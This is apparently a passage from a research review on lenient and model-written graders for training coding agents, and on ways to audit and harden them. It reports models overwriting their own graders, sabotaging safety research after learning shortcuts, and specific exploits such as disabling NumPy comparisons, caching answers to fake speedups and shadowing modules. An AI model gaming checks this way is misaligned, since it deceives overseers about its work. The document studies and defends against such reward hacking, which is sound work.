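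Letting a model alter its own grader encourages shortcuts even more strongly. In another study in the review, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. But when eight models trained with tests they could overwrite, only two learned to overwrite them.

In the experiment most relevant to shared errors, researchers replaced the correct reference answers to math problems with wrong answers that the model itself had given, so the grader rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. The setup is similar to using a grader whose expected values come from a related model's faulty solution. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

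### Reconciling the small and large effects

Zhang's result and the collapses in the "python" experiment are compatible. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from problem to problem, so a wrong program that passes one problem's tests gains nothing on the next. On problems the model can solve, a wrong program that passes also earns no more reward than a correct one. The word "python", by contrast, worked on every problem, including those the model couldn't solve.

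The gaps in model-written graders could be scattered or systematic. If a model forgets to test for a comma in one task and for an empty file in another, training against its graders may do little damage. But if it habitually checks only the exit code, code that swallows errors will pass thousands of tasks, and training will reward the graded model for writing it. The sham graders in SWE-Universe, which only searched the code for certain words, were potentially of this kind. A shared-author effect would add to the danger, because the graded model would already take the shortcut fairly often before training, and the more often it does so, the more damage the training does.

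Nobody has tested this with model-written graders. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found no training experiments on graders for agents. Of the 46 studies they reviewed that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Rajan notes that a project called Arctic-SWE has since strengthened the tests in three sets of agent tasks and reported better results from training on them. This suggests that lenient tests may lower the performance of larger models more than that of Zhang's.

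Lenient graders can harm a model's wider behaviour as well as accuracy. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which a model first learned about possible shortcuts and then trained in real coding environments whose graders accepted them. The model learned to take the shortcuts and also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by attempting to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions described the shortcuts as acceptable, the model still took them, but the wider bad behaviour largely disappeared. The harm therefore seems to depend on whether the model understands the shortcuts as cheating.

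Zhang points out that the wrong programs accepted in MBPP read as honest attempts. Rewarding them may make a model slightly worse at programming without teaching it to cheat. Among the wrong repairs in SWE-smith's data, the patch with a prepared table of answers looks like cheating, but another, which loads 400 of the 589 components it should, could be unfinished work.

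## Checks that expose a lenient grader

A model is a poor judge of a grader it wrote, because it tends to test the grader on solutions that fit its own assumptions. It is more reliable to run the grader on work whose correct verdict is already known, or to deliberately alter the grader or an answer and see whether the verdict changes.

### Submissions that should fail

The easiest check is to run the grader on an environment that no agent has touched. This catches tasks that start out solved and rules that accept missing work. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes weak graders for office work that gave blank templates or unedited files more than 80% of the marks. *Anchor* (2026), which sets tasks in the business software Odoo, runs the grader for each of its 300 tasks on both an untouched environment and a reference solution. Every untouched environment earned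 zero and every reference solution earned the full reward. Zhang and colleagues automated the check in the Veritas system. If a new grader crashes or accepts work known to be wrong, such as the initial state, the agent that wrote the grader has to rewrite it.

The table shows how the graders for the contacts task do on this check and on four broken scripts, assuming that `contacts.csv` contains none of the example's addresses.

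| Submission | Exit code only | Columns only | Fewer rows | Example only | Sound grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No script at all | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Blank `dedupe.py` | **Pass** | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Copies the file unchanged | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Writes only the header | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Special-cases the example | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |

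Submitting the untouched environment exposes none of the four weak graders. Submitting a blank file exposes the one that checks only the exit code, because Python runs an empty script without an error. The grader that uses only the visible example looks sound until someone submits the shortcut it lets through. This kind of check therefore finds only the flaws that its broken submissions exploit.

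### The six-check audit in VerifierBench

Yin and colleagues had to make sure that their hidden cases, and the benchmarks' original graders, were right before they could score any model with them. Their audit has six checks:

1. **Replay.** Run the original grader on every case and compare its verdict with the label the researchers gave the case when they built it.
2. **Repeatability.** Run it again from the same starting state. The verdict must not change.
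3. **Provenance.** Tie every recorded verdict to the exact contents of the case and the version of the grader.
4. **Consistent labels.** Two cases that give the grader identical information must not have opposite labels.
5. **Trivial baselines.** Try a grader that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution. The cases must expose all three.
6. **Mutation testing.** Alter one check in the grader. At least one case must then get a different verdict.

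When a grader and a label disagreed, the researchers checked the task's requirements to decide which was wrong. The audit removed 45 of the 267 original tasks, most of them because of the skipped-test fault in Terminal-Bench. In another Terminal-Bench task, the grader opened a web page to check whether a harmful script triggered an alert. If the browser failed to start, the grader detected no alert and passed the page. Another grader gave opposite verdicts on the same case.

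The trivial baselines test the collection of cases rather than the grader. For the contacts task, any wrong script exposes the grader that accepts everything, and the reference solution exposes the one that rejects everything. To expose the grader that accepts only the reference, the collection needs a correct script with different output, such as one that keeps the last row for each address where the reference keeps the first. Without such a script, a grader that demanded the reference's exact output would judge every case correctly.

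Mutation testing is a stricter test of the cases because it checks whether they detect deliberate changes to the grader. If someone deletes the assertion that no address occurs twice from the sound version of the contacts grader, the script that copies the file unchanged will pass, and the cases detect the deletion. If someone deletes the assertion that rows are unchanged, the cases detect it only if they include a script that keeps the right addresses but damages the names. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such changes by removing required checks, making conditions always true or altering how a grader handles test results. The cases detected every change, and a crash did not count as detection.

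Mutation testing can't reveal a check that the grader lacks. The exit-code grader has a single assertion, and deleting it changes the verdict on a missing script from fail to pass, so the grader passes the mutation test even though it is lenient. Replay would catch the problem only if someone had included a script, such as the one that writes only the header, and labelled it as wrong.

### Corrupting a correct answer

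In ordinary software development, mutation testing alters a program to check that its tests catch the change. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, gives the example of flipping a `<` to a `>` and confirming that at least one test fails. Barnes recommends this especially when a single agent writes both the code and its tests. The equivalent for a grader is to damage a correct answer and confirm that the grader rejects it.

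Shi and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used coding models to generate 603 graders for office tasks. All 603 gave the reference answers full marks. For 38 tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document, an error that would make it useless in practice. None of the 38 graders failed the damaged document, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 lowered the score for one item, but they averaged it with many others, so the total fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. Shi and colleagues recommend making the key facts a strict requirement and giving partial credit only for the rest.

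This is some of the clearest evidence that model-written graders can be lenient, and it shows that a perfect score on the reference proves little. However, the trial covers only one error per document and doesn't compare these graders with ones written by people.

Rajan applied the same idea to 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science without using a model. A program scaled the reference's outputs, added noise, shuffled rows or filled in missing values to produce 780 wrong answers. Thirty-five graders rejected every clearly wrong output that fell outside their stated precision. Four accepted values that were scaled or corrupted too far, and one checked only the row count and the minimum value of each table, so it gave full reward when every location was missing. Rajan's attacks with Claude models had found none of these five faults. Corrupting the outputs reveals loose tolerances and fields that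 the grader never reads, which an attacker looking for a way to avoid the work can miss.

For the contacts task, one could take the correct output and duplicate a row, delete a row, blank out a name, or reverse the row order. Each of the first three changes should make the grader fail the output. Reversing the order should not, so that change also exposes a grader that requires alphabetical order.

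Testing a grader only on obviously damaged outputs can overstate its reliability. For this reason, *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) switched to harder changes after its grader rejected the obvious ones. On 100 held-out tasks, the grader accepted 3 of 800 wrong outputs and rejected 6 of 400 correct ones.

Some changes make no difference to the result, so failing to detect one isn't always a fault, and large counts of undetected changes are hard to interpret. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which builds long tasks for agents that operate a computer, about a third of the mutations (5,929 of 17,857) went undetected, and some of them may have been harmless. Of the paper's 135 final graders, 76 had compared only values computed during the run, so they could accept outputs that agreed with each other but were all wrong. Corruption is well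 suited to finding this weakness. The paper's remedy was to replace the run's values with values from the reference. A contacts grader would have the same weakness if it compared the number of rows with a total that the script itself had printed.

### Running new tests on the reference solution

Tests added to fix a lenient grader can themselves be wrong. A common safeguard, or gate, is to run each new test on the reference solution and discard the test if it fails. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write 111 tests to block wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct repair. Rajan inspected six such tests from a run without the gate and found a concrete bug in each. One asserted that a function decodes HTML symbols when it is meant to encode them.

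The gate doesn't check whether a test blocks the shortcut it was written for. Rajan first used a model judge to decide this, then checked the judge's decisions by running the tests. With the gate in place, 42 decisions that a test blocked a wrong patch could be checked this way, and 16 were false because the test passed on both the correct repair and the wrong patch. In the run without a gate, the judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

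A better rule is to keep a test only if it passes on the reference and fails on the wrong patch. Rajan later applied this rule to the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, where a wider search had raised the number of wrong repairs found from 60 to 324. For 290 of them, models wrote a test that met both conditions. Models also judged which repairs were wrong, but each test was checked by running the code.

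Such a test blocks one shortcut but may miss others. Requiring the contacts output to have at least one row meets both conditions for the script that writes only a header, but it doesn't catch a script that deletes the last contact and keeps every duplicate. A new test may also reject more than intended. Rajan ran the tests for 12 wrong DeepSWE patches on all 437 passing patches for the same tasks, and they rejected 19 patches besides those 12. Nobody has reviewed the 19, so they could be wrong patches or correct ones rejected by mistake.

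A reference solution can reveal that a grader is too strict only if the grader blocks something the reference uses. Zhong and colleagues found this on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. They checked repairs to the grader only against the reference, which did not use the standard function for loading custom code. When one repair blocked that function, the reference still passed, but the grader rejected every honest attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, up from 2% and 10%. After the researchers relaxed two defences, the grader accepted 98% and 92% of honest attempts and still blocked all the attacks in the evaluation.

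### One model attacks and another repairs

In adversarial hardening, a model looks for the broken submissions. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) begins by moving the grader into a separate container, which receives only a list of expected output files. On the contacts task, this would stop an agent from leaving a file called `csv.py` beside the grader, where Python might load it instead of its own CSV module.

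One model, the attacker, then reads the grader's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds and a judge model agrees that it cheated, another model repairs the grader or shortens the list of files. The repair must pass three checks: a review for weakened or changed requirements, a rerun of known good solutions, and a new attempt at the task by a model that has not seen the grader. The attacker then tries to cheat the repaired grader, and the process repeats for up to 15 rounds.

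The small model GPT-5.6 Luna ran the loop for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and three stronger models tested the result. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Tester | Attacks: original | Separate container | After the loop | Attacks with grader's code: original | After the loop | Honest attempts: original | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 | 19.9 | 7.8 | 82.4 | 49.3 | 90.5 | 92.5 |
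| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 | 99.3 | 63.1 | 93.1 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 19.9 | 8.2 | 83.3 | 40.2 | 80.7 | 79.1 |

For two of the three testers, the separate container accounts for more than half of the improvement. The loop's protection is far from complete, since Opus 5 still got past the hardened graders in 63.1% of attempts when it could read them. An agent in training normally can't read them, but it may find the same gaps over thousands of attempts.

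Repeated attacks find flaws that a single repair misses. In one task, the submission could replace the grader's tests with its own, so the repairing model restricted which files the grader accepted from the submission. The attacker then disabled a comparison function in NumPy, the numerical library that the tests used. The repairing model replaced that function, but the attacker found a way to overwrite the replacement too, so the repairing model moved the comparisons into the tests themselves. Opus 5 later failed in all three attempts against this version, but succeeded in all three against a grader that had been repaired only once and still relied on NumPy's function.

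How often the grader rejects honest work depends heavily on the three steps. Without them, 71.2% of Opus 5's honest attempts passed, compared with 91.2% with all three. But attacks with access to the code succeeded slightly less often without the steps, at 57.5%. An earlier version of the loop by Zhong and colleagues had only the new attempt as a safeguard, and the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the repaired grader rejected solutions that had legitimately added a regularisation term, because it compared a program's gradients with a reference.

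Some tasks cannot be fixed by changing the grader. Zhong and colleagues mention one that requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it. From inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

### Graders designed to withstand attack

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) hardened their graders while building them. The benchmark has 69 tasks with 574 steps in total, and an agent starts each step from the code it left after the previous step. The expected behaviour comes from material that existed before the benchmark, such as a language's official test suite, a published protocol or the recorded output of an older program, so whoever writes the grader doesn't have to work out most expected results.

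Several rules target particular shortcuts. The tests for each step's new requirements must fail on the previous step's code, so an agent that leaves the code unchanged earns nothing. Official tests are public, so some graders also use altered versions whose answers an agent can't have memorised. The grader rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the reward. If fewer tests run in a group than should, the step scores zero. This rule would have prevented the fault with skipped tests in Terminal-Bench.

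The researchers also attacked their own graders. One submission for a cryptography task stored its answers and returned them when an input repeated, which made a function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call. The team tested each new check on the attack that prompted it and on the reference solutions, and engineers reviewed every task in two rounds. Zeng, Liu and Lin list attacks that no longer work but don't report the overall attack success rate before and after the new checks, so the benefit is hard to compare with that of the hardening loop.

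For the contacts task, an existing database program could count the distinct addresses. This would guard against a bug in the grader's own counting, but not against a misreading of the task, because the author still has to tell the database to ignore letter case.

### When the same family writes the broken work

These checks can miss a lenient grader because a model often writes the broken submissions, and it may overlook the same cases as the model that wrote the grader. For example, if both models come from the same family and neither accounts for commas within names, none of the broken scripts will split rows at the wrong comma, and the grader will pass every check.

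Mechanical mutation avoids much of this problem because it applies fixed rules instead of relying on a model to choose plausible mistakes. A rule might delete `.lower()` from the reference script. If the script still passes, the grader's hidden file has no addresses that differ only in case. But such rules make small, local changes, and probably none of them would replace Python's CSV reader with hand-written code that splits each line at the commas.

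Models can write more realistic faults than mechanical mutation produces. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites studies in which model-written mutants were more varied than mechanical ones and often failed the same tests as real faults. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a model has to write a faulty program that passes the existing tests but fails a hidden, more thorough set. The hidden tests provide an independent check on whether the program is wrong. The model still chooses which faults to try, so a model family's blind spot can return at that stage.

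The objection also doesn't apply to execution against a reference if the reference comes from a source other than the grader's author. Most of Rajan's references came from developers' code, but in pipelines such as the one behind DeepSeek-V3.2, the grader's author also writes the reference, so both can contain the same mistake. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) guards against a related problem in formally verified programs, where one agent writes a specification and another writes code to satisfy it. It counts their agreement only if the code doesn't simply call the specification and the verifier rejects every deliberately altered version of the specification.

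The objection also applies to adversarial hardening, but Zhong and colleagues argue that similarity can be an advantage. An attacker from the same generation as the graded model will tend to produce the same exploits, so it should find the ones that matter. The argument is persuasive for deliberate shortcuts, though Zhong and colleagues did not test it. It doesn't extend to misreadings, because an attacker told to cheat has no reason to submit work that it judges correct. The judge could also share the misreading. In the hardening study, GPT-5.6 Sol decided which attacks counted as cheating, including its own.

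In Zeng, Zhong and colleagues' study, hardening did carry over to other model families. A GPT model did the hardening, and attack success without access to the code fell by 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 83% for Claude Opus 5 and 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a second set of 155 tasks, the reductions were 71%, 61% and 61%. There is no consistent sign that the graders held up better or worse against GPT models than against the others. Only GPT models ran the hardening loop, so nobody knows whether a Claude model would have found different gaps.

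Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, directly compared using the same model family with using a different one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote tests for Python programs, and a mutation tool listed the mechanical faults those tests missed. Then either the same Claude model or GPT-5.6 Terra wrote more tests to catch those faults. An early analysis found a very large advantage for the other family (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶), but this came almost entirely from an output limit that cut off the more verbose model's replies. After the correction, the first experiment showed no clear difference.

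In a second experiment, both models started from identical tests, with five repetitions on each of four programs. The Claude model caught 78% of the remaining faults on average, and the GPT model's rate was 17.8 percentage points higher (95% interval 3.9 to 34.7). Much of that gap comes from a single repetition, and part comes from technical failures in one of the two set-ups, including more replies cut short. The faults were also mechanical, not mistakes that Claude models tend to make, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the GPT model is better at finding the mistakes Claude tends to miss or just better at writing tests.
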